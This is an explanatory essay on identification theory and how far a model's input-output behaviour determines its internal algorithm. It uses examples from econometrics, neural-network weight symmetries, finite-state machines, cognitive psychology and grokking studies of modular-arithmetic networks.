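# When behaviour can determine which internal algorithm a model is running

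## What it means to identify an algorithm from behaviour

Identification theory, a part of econometrics and statistics, studies what can be inferred from data about the process that produced them. Economists developed it in the first half of the twentieth century for markets, where they could record prices and sales but could not observe what buyers and sellers would have done at other prices. The same problem arises for a trained model, a neural network whose numerical settings come from fitting examples and not from a programmer. Anyone with access can give the model inputs and record its outputs, but it is harder to establish how the model computes them. Two models that agree on every test so far may compute their answers differently or pursue different goals.

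Three short programs for adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n illustrate the difficulty. The first is a loop that starts from zero and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. The second computes n(n+1)/2. The third looks up the answer in a stored table, which is correct up to n = 100, and returns 0 for anything larger. All three give the same answers for every n from 1 to 100. At n = 101 the loop and the formula return 5151 and the table returns 0, so one more test distinguishes the table from the other two. No such test can distinguish the loop from the formula, because their outputs agree for every n.

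*Behaviour* is what an observer can record from outside: the outputs, or the output probabilities, on given inputs. A *function* is the complete mapping from every possible input to an output, however it is computed. An *algorithm* is the sequence of steps and intermediate quantities that computes a function. The table computes a different function from the loop, while the loop and the formula are different algorithms for the same function. An observer therefore has to make two inferences, first from finite behaviour to the function and then from the function to the algorithm. The first is uncertain because a hundred correct answers are consistent with infinitely many functions that differ past n = 100. The second remains uncertain even if the observer has every output.

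The distinction between these gaps matters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, warn that two models with identical input-output behaviour may run radically different computations, one relying on robust features of the input and the other on brittle shortcuts. They are right, but a shortcut is brittle only if it gives a wrong answer on some input. A well-chosen test can therefore catch a model that relies on one, as it can catch the table, but no such test would catch the formula.

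### Marr's levels

These terms correspond to levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982). Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is the theory of the computation, which covers what the device does (addition) and why addition is the right operation for prices. The second level is a representation for the numbers and an algorithm for transforming them, such as Arabic numerals and the rule of adding the last digits first and carrying. The third level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register on very different hardware. Marr considered the levels only loosely connected, with a wide choice at each, so knowing the function is not enough to determine the algorithm.

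*Function* corresponds to the "what" in Marr's top level, and *algorithm* to his middle level. *Mechanism*, meaning the parts of a particular network and the causal links between them that carry out an algorithm, fits better into an older, four-level version of the scheme. That version, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, puts mechanisms and the hardware that realises them on separate levels. For example, copying a network to a different make of chip changes the hardware but keeps the mechanism.

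Behaviour can still carry evidence about algorithms. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways at the limits of their performance. He and Poggio had once proposed an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, and experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it. The summing programs have limits too. On a machine that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, with one bit for the sign, the largest possible number is 2,147,483,647. At n = 50,000 the loop gives the right answer, 1,250,025,000. The formula, if it multiplies before it halves, gives a wrong answer because the intermediate product, 2,500,050,000, is too large to store. The loop and the formula therefore agree in exact arithmetic but compute different functions on this machine, and a test can detect the difference.

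### The definitions

Let θ stand for a hypothesis about the process behind the data, and let E stand for an experiment, that is, the inputs somebody tries and the quantities they record. Each hypothesis predicts a probability distribution for the data, P(θ, E). For a program without randomness, all the probability falls on one output per input. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are *observationally equivalent* under E if

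P(θ, E) = P(θ′, E).

The hypothesis θ is *identified* under E if no other hypothesis under consideration is observationally equivalent to it. The *identified set* contains every hypothesis that predicts the same data as the true one. When the set has several members but excludes some hypotheses, economists call this *partial identification*.

If the hypotheses are the three summing programs and the loop is the true one, then all three remain in the identified set when E covers n = 1 to 100. When E covers every n, the set shrinks to the loop and the formula. The same experiment would have identified the table if the table had been the true program, so whether the algorithm is identified depends on which program is true as well as on the experiment. It also depends on the list of hypotheses, because if the formula were ruled out on other grounds, testing every n would identify the loop.

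The range of the experiment matters as much as the number of trials. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the many meanings of "identification" in econometrics, gives the example of an experimenter who chooses a temperature and records an outcome. However often she repeats the experiment, she learns how the outcomes are distributed only at temperatures she can reach. Likewise, repeating the tests from 1 to 100 a million times would not rule out the table.

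Conditions that seem to single out one hypothesis may also fit others, as in Marr's cash register example. Marr derived four properties from what shoppers expect of a bill: zero changes nothing, order makes no difference, grouping makes no difference, and every number has an inverse that cancels it. Other operations besides addition have these properties, although Marr held it to be a mathematical theorem that they define addition. For example, a till that cubes the prices, adds the cubes and takes the cube root of the total has all four, and it charges about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. One more condition rules out every operation except addition: raising the price of an item by some amount must raise the bill by the same amount.

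Researchers often care more about some feature of a hypothesis than about the whole hypothesis. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave the theory its general formulation, including the definition of observational equivalence. (They called a hypothesis a "structure" and the set of hypotheses under consideration a "model", which does not mean a trained model.) In their definition, a feature is identified if it has the same value in every hypothesis equivalent to the true one. Suppose that an output y equals abx plus random noise, where an experimenter sets x and the numbers a and b are unknown. Doubling a and halving b leaves every prediction unchanged, so the product ab is identified but a and b individually are not.

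Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, supplied a test for such cases. It uses the information matrix, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to small changes in the parameters. Under weak regularity conditions the parameters are *locally* identified, meaning that no nearby values predict the same data, exactly when this matrix is nonsingular. In the example, with normally distributed noise, the matrix is proportional to

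[ b²  ab ]
[ ab  a² ]

and its determinant, a²b² − (ab)², is zero. The test covers only the neighbourhood of a point. If the data depend on θ², the values 3 and −3 are equivalent although neither has an equivalent neighbour. Nor does the test apply to a choice between the loop and the formula, since no series of small changes leads from one to the other. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, have carried the wider notion of identifiability over to explanations of neural networks, and found that many different circuits, or subsets of a network's parts, can account for the behaviour of one small network.

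### What more data can cure

Uncertainty from a small sample is a separate problem from identification. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps, first from the observations to the probability distribution behind them, then from that distribution to the equations that describe economic behaviour. To study identification, he took the distribution as fully known, although no finite sample reveals it exactly, and looked at what remained undetermined. A larger sample helps only with the first step. It follows, as Dufour and Hsiao (2008) note, that no method can consistently estimate an unidentified parameter, that is, converge on its true value as data accumulate.

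Koopmans's steps resemble the two gaps, with one difference. His economist approaches the distribution by collecting more observations of the same kind, but a tester who draws inputs only from 1 to 100 cannot determine the whole function by drawing more from that range.

Missing answers make a good worked case, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, uses them to explain partial identification. Suppose that a survey of a random sample asks about income, that a fifth of the people do not reply, and that half of those who do reply earn less than some amount d. The share of the population below d is then

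0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × m,

where m is the share below d among people who did not reply. Since m could be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A sample ten times as large brings ten times as many replies and ten times as many refusals, and the interval keeps its width. A researcher who assumes that the silent fifth earn the same as everyone else gets a single figure, 0.5. That assumption produced the precision, and Manski thinks it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

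Such bounds go back at least to the economist Ragnar Frisch in 1934, but by Manski's account most twentieth-century researchers treated identification as all or nothing and adopted whatever assumptions would yield a single value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits Manski with starting the systematic alternative in 1989. Researchers using this approach start with the data and the weakest believable assumptions, report the whole identified set, then add stronger assumptions one at a time to show how far each shrinks it. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

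### Supply and demand

The textbook example of an identification problem is a market. A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers would take at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity that sellers would offer. The price and quantity on a given day lie where the curves cross. Lewbel traces the problem to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron sloped upwards because it was really a supply curve, revealed by shifts in demand.

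Write the two curves as straight lines, with P for price and Q for quantity:

Q = bP + u  (demand)
Q = sP + v  (supply)

Here b and s are the slopes, and u and v stand for everything else that affects buyers and sellers from day to day. An economist has a record of only P and Q. For any two different values of b and s, setting u = Q − bP and v = Q − sP for each day makes both equations hold throughout the record. Price and quantity alone therefore can't determine either curve, however many days the record covers.

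Suppose now that this is a fish market, and that good weather at sea increases the catch but leaves demand alone. On a fine day the price falls from 10 to 8 and the quantity rises from 100 to 120. Because u has not changed, both points lie on the same demand line, and its slope is

b = (120 − 100) / (8 − 10) = −10,

which means that buyers take ten units less for each unit that the price goes up. The supply slope remains open. The good weather moved v by 20 + 2s, so a slope of 0 with a shift of 20 fits as well as a slope of 5 with a shift of 30. One feature of the market is identified and the market as a whole is not.

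Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, uses data that Kathryn Graddy collected on one dealer's sales of whiting at the Fulton fish market in New York over 111 days in 1991 and 1992. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of price and quantity has a slope of −0.54, as if a 10% higher price cut sales by 5.4%. Imbens rejects this as a measure of demand, because days with high prices may have had more buyers or less fish. Comparing days by weather gives a different estimate. The 32 stormy days had an average log price of 0.04 and an average log quantity of 8.27, against −0.29 and 8.63 on the other 79 days. Dividing the difference in quantity by the difference in price gives about −1.1, twice the slope of the fitted line. This estimate is rough because there were so few stormy days. A longer record would make both estimates more precise, but the first would still not measure the slope of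 demand.

The weather method assumes that weather affects only supply. If the fine day had also brought out more buyers and raised demand by 4 units at every price, the same two points would give 20 = −2b + 4, and b would be −8. We could not detect this shift in demand from the prices and quantities alone. Imbens concedes that such assumptions are controversial in almost every application.

An *intervention*, which sets a variable instead of only observing it, removes some of the doubt. An experimenter who landed extra fish on days chosen by coin toss would know that the extra supply was unrelated to how many buyers had planned to come. She would still have to assume that the extra fish affected their purchases only through the price. More data could not replace either the intervention or the assumption. The same problem arises outside markets, for example when an agent's choices fit many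 different reward functions. *On Structural Identifiability* (1970) examines the general case of a system with hidden internal couplings, and which experiments would determine them uniquely from input-output measurements.

Koopmans and Reiersol thought scientific honesty required researchers to choose assumptions based on prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps for simplicity, but never because those assumptions make the quantity of interest identifiable.

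They also explained when a researcher can do without the hidden structure. A forecaster who expects the market to keep working as before needs only the observable relations between its variables. The forecaster needs the curves when the structure changes, as when a government introduces a tax. Much the same holds for programs and trained models. Someone who knew a model's complete input-output function could predict its output on every input without knowing its algorithm, as long as nobody altered the model. Predicting the effect of an alteration can require knowing the algorithm. For example, changing the step "add i" to "add i²" makes the loop return the sum of the squares, but the formula has no such step to change.

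## What a complete record of inputs and outputs leaves open

Suppose an observer has an error-free record of a trained network's output for every possible input. As the summing programs showed, such a record can fail to determine which algorithm the network is running. It may still reveal a good deal about the network's internals, but how much depends on which other machines the observer considers possible.

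### Network weights

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the *weights*, adds a constant, the *bias*, and applies a fixed curve, the *nonlinearity*, to the total. One common nonlinearity, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Here is a network with one input, x, and two ReLU neurons:

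f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 2) + 5 · ReLU(x + 1)

At x = 4 the neurons output 6 and 5, so the network outputs 3 × 6 + 5 × 5 = 43. Swapping the order of the neurons doesn't change this sum. Neither does multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, because 3 · ReLU(2x − 2) and 0.3 · ReLU(20x − 20) both equal 18 at x = 4. Both changes preserve the output at every x, and any positive factor would work in place of 10. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats networks that differ only in these two ways as equivalent, and studies conditions under which the function determines everything else.

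A complete record of inputs and outputs can reveal which algorithm a small network is running. Suppose the graph of a network's output is flat up to x = −1, rises with slope 5 between x = −1 and x = 1, and rises with slope 11 after that. An observer who knows that the network has a single layer of two ReLU neurons can infer that one neuron switches on at −1 and the other at 1, and that the incoming weight times the outgoing weight is 5 for the first and 6 for the second. She cannot tell whether the 6 is 2 × 3 or 20 × 0.3, but this hardly matters for the algorithm, since the neuron computes the same quantity in different units. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) builds on a method by Rolnick and Kording that reconstructs the weights of larger ReLU networks from the boundaries at which neurons switch on or off.

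The first general theorems concerned a different nonlinearity, tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a tanh network has one layer between input and output and no redundant neurons, its function determines its weights up to the order of the neurons and their signs. (Reversing the sign of everything that enters and leaves a tanh neuron does not change the network's output.) Charles Fefferman extended the result in 1994 to any number of layers. His proof feeds complex numbers into the function. The function goes to infinity at certain inputs, and the pattern of these points encodes the number of layers, their widths and the weights.

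Fefferman's proof relies on conditions that Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) list in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*. No weight or bias may be zero, no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron may not be a fraction with a denominator below a certain limit. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range meet these conditions with probability 1. But Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that such networks are not typical in practice, because every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers must be connected and every neuron must have a bias.

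Their own theorem has a single condition on the weights: no two neurons in a layer may be *clones*, with the same incoming weights and the same bias. Clones defeat identification whatever the nonlinearity, because only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Outgoing weights of 3 and 5 give the same function as 1 and 7. Vlačić and Bölcskei constructed special nonlinearities for which the absence of clones is enough, and these curves come as close as one likes to tanh or to the clipped ReLU, which levels off at 1. The theorem does not extend to the clipped ReLU itself. Writing ρ for that curve,

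ρ(x) − ½ρ(2x) − ½ρ(2x − 1) = 0 for every x,

so three neurons, none of them a clone of another, can sit in a network and contribute nothing. Suppose now that one of the special curves differs from ρ by less than a billionth everywhere. The three neurons then leave a trace in the output, as the theorem requires, but the trace is smaller than two billionths. An observer who rounds to six decimal places would miss it.

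Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when no reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one into the other. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1 both equal x, but the neurons switch at 0 in the first and at −1 in the second. Researchers call such cases hidden symmetries. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), randomly chosen weights have a nonzero chance of having no hidden symmetries if the layers never widen from input to output, or if all of them are wider than the input. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that there is not yet a general description of which weights produce the same function in ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer (a layer between input and output).

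Language models add *attention* layers, in which each position in a text takes in information from other positions according to computed scores. The scores depend on two tables of weights, the queries and the keys, only through their product, so a change in one table can be offset by a change in the other. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that for one common type of attention layer, this freedom and a similar one in the tables that carry the information onward account for all weight settings that give the same outputs, provided that the tables have full rank. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) still listed the identifiability of deep non-linear attention as an open problem. By October, *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) had a theorem about such products,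 though not the separate tables, for networks that consist only of attention layers. The theorem does not cover some of these networks, because one layer may make all positions identical, and the scores in later layers then have no detectable effect. It also does not cover working language models, which contain other kinds of layer.

Behaviour does constrain the numbers in a model's final layer. A model typically computes its output scores by applying a fixed linear step to these numbers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that if two models behave identically, and neither is degenerate in certain ways, then an invertible linear map plus a constant shift converts one model's final-layer numbers into the other's. The two final layers therefore hold the same information, arranged in the same way up to a change of coordinates, although the earlier layers may have computed it in quite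 different ways.

The assumptions behind these theorems limit how far they apply to a large trained network. They take the nonlinearity as known and compare only networks of a stated class, but a machine outside that class may compute the same function. For example, a recurrent network, which reuses the same weights at every step, has a feed-forward copy with identical outputs if it runs for a fixed number of steps. The theorems also exclude redundant parts, whereas a large network may well contain neurons that never switch on or attention components that duplicate each other. Finally, they assume exact outputs over a continuous range of inputs, but someone who can only type text into a language model cannot shift its input by a millionth and check for a change of slope.

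Even perfectly recovered weights would not be enough to identify the algorithm. Developers already have the weights of their own models and can compute every multiplication in them, but the multiplications alone do not show which intermediate quantities matter. Méloux and colleagues had all the weights of a small network and still found many rival circuits for it. Researchers had to study small networks that do clock arithmetic closely to tell a "clock" algorithm from a "pizza" one.

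### The smallest machine and the actual machine

Mathematicians know exactly what behaviour determines about a simpler kind of device, the *finite-state machine*, which has a fixed number of internal states. It reads one symbol at a time, moves to a state that depends on the symbol and its current state, and gives an output that depends on the new state.

One machine reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It needs only two states and switches between them at each 1. A second machine counts the 1s modulo 4, cycling through states 0, 1, 2 and 3. It reports "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3. The two machines give the same output on every input string.

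John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a machine's behaviour determines the smallest machine that can produce it, apart from the names of its states. Two strings are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both never leads to different outputs. The smallest machine has one state for each group of equivalent strings. In the example, the strings 1 and 111 leave the counter in states 1 and 3, but they belong to the same group because the counter's reports agree after every continuation. There are two groups in all, and the smallest machine is the parity machine.

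Behaviour therefore determines which distinctions every machine in the identified set must make, but the actual machine may make more. If an engineer rewires the counter so that a lamp lights only in state 0, the lamp shows when the number of 1s is a multiple of 4. Rewiring the parity machine's output could not achieve this, because that machine is in the same state after two 1s as after four.

Everything above assumes that we have the complete behaviour. In 1956 Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding in symbols and watching the output. He proved that, for any finite experiment, other machines would have responded in the same way but would behave differently in some longer experiment. For example, a parity machine with an added counter could match an ordinary one through the millionth symbol and then give the opposite answer. This is the same problem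 as with the summing table, but with a limit of a million instead of 100.

If the experimenter can restart the machine and knows that it has at most n states, she can determine its behaviour completely by testing strings of up to 2n − 1 symbols. For n = 10 she needs at most 2¹⁹ strings of 0s and 1s, about half a million, if she records the output after every symbol. For n = 50 the number is 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. A bound on the states of a neural network is easy to find but too large to be useful in practice. A recurrent network that carries forward 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could have up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ states.

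Dana Angluin published a much faster method in 1987, for a learner who has a teacher. The learner can ask for the machine's output on a particular string, which is called a membership query. She can also propose a complete machine, and if it is wrong, the teacher gives her a string on which it fails. For the parity machine, the learner finds that the output after 1 differs from the output before any symbol, so the machine must have a second state. She then finds that 11 returns the machine to the first state and that 0 leaves the state unchanged. She proposes the two-state machine, and the teacher confirms it.

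Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) bound the number of queries. With m states in the smallest machine, k symbols in the alphabet and counterexamples of at most n symbols, the learner needs at most

(m + mk)m + m log n

membership queries and m proposals. For 50 states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 100 symbols, that comes to fewer than 7,900 membership queries and 50 proposals, compared with 6 × 10²⁹ strings. The teacher makes the difference. Infinitely many machines fit any finite set of membership queries, as course notes from the University of Warsaw observe, so the learner cannot do without someone who already knows whether the proposal is right. Nobody can play that part for a trained model. Testers can try random inputs instead and look for a disagreement, which makes it likely that the proposal is right on most inputs of the kind they tried, but rare exceptions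 can escape them.

Even with a perfect teacher, Angluin's method returns the smallest machine with the correct input-output behaviour. Applied to the modulo-4 counter, it would make the same queries and get the same answers as for the equivalent two-state machine, so it would return the two-state machine.

### Representations and response times in psychology

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s about how people imagine objects. Some thought people use something like a picture, a spatial array of points. Others thought the mind stores abstract statements, or propositions, about shapes and positions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide between them, because an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it.

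His proof divides a theory into three operations. E encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, T transforms one representation into another, and D turns the final representation into a response. Let f be a one-to-one translation from the first theory's representations into those of a second theory, and let f⁻¹ be the reverse translation. The second theory can then use

E\* = f E,  T\* = f T f⁻¹,  D\* = D f⁻¹,

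with the operations in each product applied from right to left. Running all three gives D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E, and since each f⁻¹ cancels the f beside it, the result is D T E, exactly the response of the first theory. The new transformation need not be clumsy. If f replaces positive numbers by their logarithms and T is multiplication, T\* is simply addition.

Anderson applied this to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or mirrored. In a picture theory, people turn an array of dots in small steps until it is upright, then compare it with a stored letter. In Anderson's matching propositional theory, they hold a list of lines, lengths and angles, and change one number, the angle of the letter's axis, by the same small amount at each step. If a step covers 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes twelve steps in either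 theory. To make the response times match, Anderson had to assume that corresponding steps take equally long. He thought that knowledge of the brain might one day rule out such an assumption, but that nobody had that knowledge yet.

In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Frederick Hayes-Roth replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He objected, among other things, to the idea that an invertible function links the corresponding states of rival theories. The objection has force because Anderson's conditions exclude a representation that discards distinctions the other theory keeps. Anderson's construction also copies the first theory step for step, and he accepted that the difference between two such theories becomes almost meaningless. His pairs are therefore more like a neuron before and after rescaling than like the loop and the formula, which go through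 different numbers of steps. The proof shows that behaviour cannot determine the format in which a system stores information, but it leaves open whether experiments that also measure time could distinguish some rival algorithms.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading advocate of propositions, also rejected Anderson's conclusion. Any theory can fit the response times if the theorist is free to choose how long each step takes. Pylyshyn wanted theorists to first commit to a fixed *architecture*, a set of basic operations that the mind uses in every task and that do not change with what a person believes or wants. Response times and errors, compared across many tasks, would then narrow the choice of algorithm. He gave most weight to how much longer some inputs take than others, which he called relative complexity evidence. On a given computer, for example, the summing loop takes about twice as long for n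 = 2,000 as for n = 1,000, while the formula takes the same time for both. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that such evidence cannot decide between models of the mind unless somebody also links their steps to states of the brain. A programmer could, for example, add a useless delay to the formula that grows with n. A rising response time would therefore fit both programs, although a constant one would count strongly against the loop.

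James Townsend had found much the same asymmetry in research on memory. In 1966 Saul Sternberg reported that when people check whether an item belongs to a short memorised list, their response time rises in a straight line with the length of the list. Many psychologists concluded that people check the items *serially*, one after another. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains that a *parallel* search, which works on all the items at once, can produce the same straight line. If a serial search takes 40 milliseconds per item on average, four items take 160. A parallel search with a fixed total capacity, shared equally among the unfinished items, starts each of the four at a quarter of full speed and speeds up the remaining items as others finish. If finishing times vary randomly according to an exponential distribution, the next item is done after another 40 milliseconds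 on average, however many remain, so the total is again 160.

Sternberg's data excluded parallel searches with unlimited capacity. If every item took 40 milliseconds on average, regardless of how many others were in progress, the slowest of one, two, three and four items would take about 40, 60, 73 and 83 milliseconds on average, so the curve would flatten. But testing longer lists and more volunteers could not distinguish the serial search from the parallel one with limited capacity.

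A different experiment can, if the experimenter finds two changes to the task, each slowing a different part of the mental process and leaving the other alone, and applies them separately and together. Suppose each part takes 100 milliseconds normally and 150 when slowed. The total times in milliseconds would be as follows.

| Arrangement | Neither slowed | First slowed | Second slowed | Both slowed |
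|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 | 250 | 250 | 300 |
| Parallel, response waits for both parts | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Parallel, response follows the faster part | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 |

In the serial arrangement, the two delays add up. In the parallel arrangement, the second delay adds no time if the response waits for both parts, and if the response follows the faster part, it slows only when both parts are delayed. Townsend reports proofs that the same contrasts hold when the times vary randomly and the parallel parts work independently. The method depends on each change affecting only one part, much as the fish-market estimate depends on weather affecting only supply. Townsend complained that many psychologists ignored such designs and kept reading straight lines as proof of serial search, sometimes on grounds of simplicity. Seventeen years later, the situation had not improved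 much in research on visual search. Thornton and Gilden, in *Parallel and Serial Processes in Visual Search*, blamed the inconclusive results on methods that could not distinguish serial from parallel search, and proposed a procedure that could.

### Which of these measurements exist for neural networks

We can learn little about most networks from their response times. A standard feed-forward network performs the same operations on every input of a given size, whatever it has learned, so it takes the same time on easy and hard questions. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering takes longer on some questions than others, and the length of the text is a rough counterpart of response time. This measure has the same weakness as the delayed formula, since a model can write more than it needs.

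A model's errors, and the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers, are plentiful and easy to collect. They can rule out an algorithm that would fail on different inputs. But a complete record of inputs and outputs already contains every error, so errors can't distinguish two algorithms that both fit that record.

Pylyshyn could only conjecture what the mind's fixed architecture was, but a network's designers know its basic operations, number of layers and arithmetic precision because they specified them. These facts rule out some algorithms. A network with 50 layers cannot carry out a million additions in a single pass when each addition needs the result of the one before, so it cannot be running the summing loop for n = 1,000,000. Many other algorithms still fit into 50 layers.

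The largest difference from psychology is that a network's internal representations can be observed directly. Anderson, who called such evidence physiological data, thought it possible in principle but unlikely, and his conclusion applies only without it. Anyone with access to a network's weights can read every intermediate number exactly and see the operations that later layers apply to it. In Anderson's proof, a theorist can assume a different representation and invent a process to compensate for the change. With the network's actual operations in view, the theorist can't freely do this.

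Anderson did warn against drawing hasty conclusions from such data. Studies of brain damage had linked the right half of the brain to spatial tasks and the left half to language, and some psychologists took this as support for mental pictures. He replied that the right half might store propositions about what a person sees, or hold the procedures for spatial tasks. The same caution applies to a neuron that becomes active whenever a network handles a certain kind of problem. Its activity alone is not enough to establish what its activation represents, or whether any later layer uses it.

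## Grokking: different algorithms for the same arithmetic

Researchers can observe every answer, output score and weight in small networks that do clock arithmetic. Given whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, these networks add them modulo p, which means they return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. On an ordinary clock, p is 12, and ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. There are only p² possible questions, or 12,769 for p = 113, so a tester can ask them all. Networks that answer every question correctly can still differ internally, and researchers disagree about how many different algorithms they have found.

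### Memorising and generalising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so a network had no hint that 5 follows 4. In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training pairs correctly within 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the held-out pairs until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to answer nearly all of them correctly. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

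A network that has memorised the answers and one that has learned the rule give the same answers on the training pairs, so a tester who records only answers needs held-out pairs to tell them apart. If the training set contains 30% of the pairs for p = 113, about 8,900 pairs remain, each with 113 possible answers. Roughly 113⁸⁹⁰⁰ functions therefore fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is modular addition. The result also depends on when the network is tested. A held-out test at 50,000 steps would have correctly shown that the network could not divide, but it would have been a poor guide to the same network at a million steps.

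The networks took longer to generalise when they had less training data. For a table of permutations of five objects, when about a quarter of the entries were available for training, removing a further 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. The networks failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised up to 95% of the entries but did not fill in the rest within the allotted time.

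Even a complete table does not determine which operation a network performs, because the symbols are arbitrary. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p gives the same table as adding modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed. Modulo 5, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. Multiplying 2 by 4 gives 3, which corresponds to adding the exponents 1 and 2 to get 3.

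### The clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network adds. The network, a one-layer transformer with p = 113, was trained on 30% of the pairs. It fitted those pairs early but took about 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data, to answer nearly all the others correctly. It turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, a method that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later named the *clock* algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

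Let w be the angle that stands for the number 1, which is 30° on an ordinary clock. The network first represents a and b by points on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb). It then multiplies coordinates to obtain the point for the sum:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score, which measures how closely c's own point lines up with that of the sum:

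cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For 4 + 4 on the ordinary clock, the answer 8 scores 1, its neighbours 7 and 9 score 0.87, and 2, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network separates them by using several circles and adding up the scores. On each circle, w is a different whole multiple k of 360°/113, and k is called the frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answers next to it total about −2.

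A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the scores and measured the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, which is high when the right answer gets a low probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The five cosines are therefore unlikely to be a by-product of some other computation.

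### Progress before the answers improve

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues used two *progress measures* to study earlier stages of training. The *restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its scores. The *excluded loss* is its loss on the training pairs when those five are removed. A network that relies on memory should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss, and one that relies on the clock should have the reverse.

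The network memorised the training pairs until epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and held-out pairs, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose. The clock algorithm was replacing memorisation on the training pairs, but this change was not visible in the ordinary loss. The held-out loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed what remained of its memorised solution.

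Both measures use only output scores on the full set of pairs, so an outside observer with the probability of every answer to every question could have calculated them. But she would have needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to look for. Barez and colleagues say researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

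### Why training moves from one solution to the other

Both solutions fit the training pairs, so something other than the fit must make training move from one to the other. This is called *inductive bias*, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the bias to *weight decay*, a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights. Training pushes up the scores for right answers, which takes large weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit that produces larger scores from the same total weight is more *efficient*, and training gradually shifts weight towards it.

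In their account, grokking needs a memorising circuit that training finds quickly and a more efficient generalising circuit that it finds slowly. They tested this in a simulation with two hard-coded tables of answers, one right everywhere and the other right only on the training data. When they made the table that was right everywhere less efficient, it never took over. When training strengthened both tables at the same speed, the delay in generalising disappeared.

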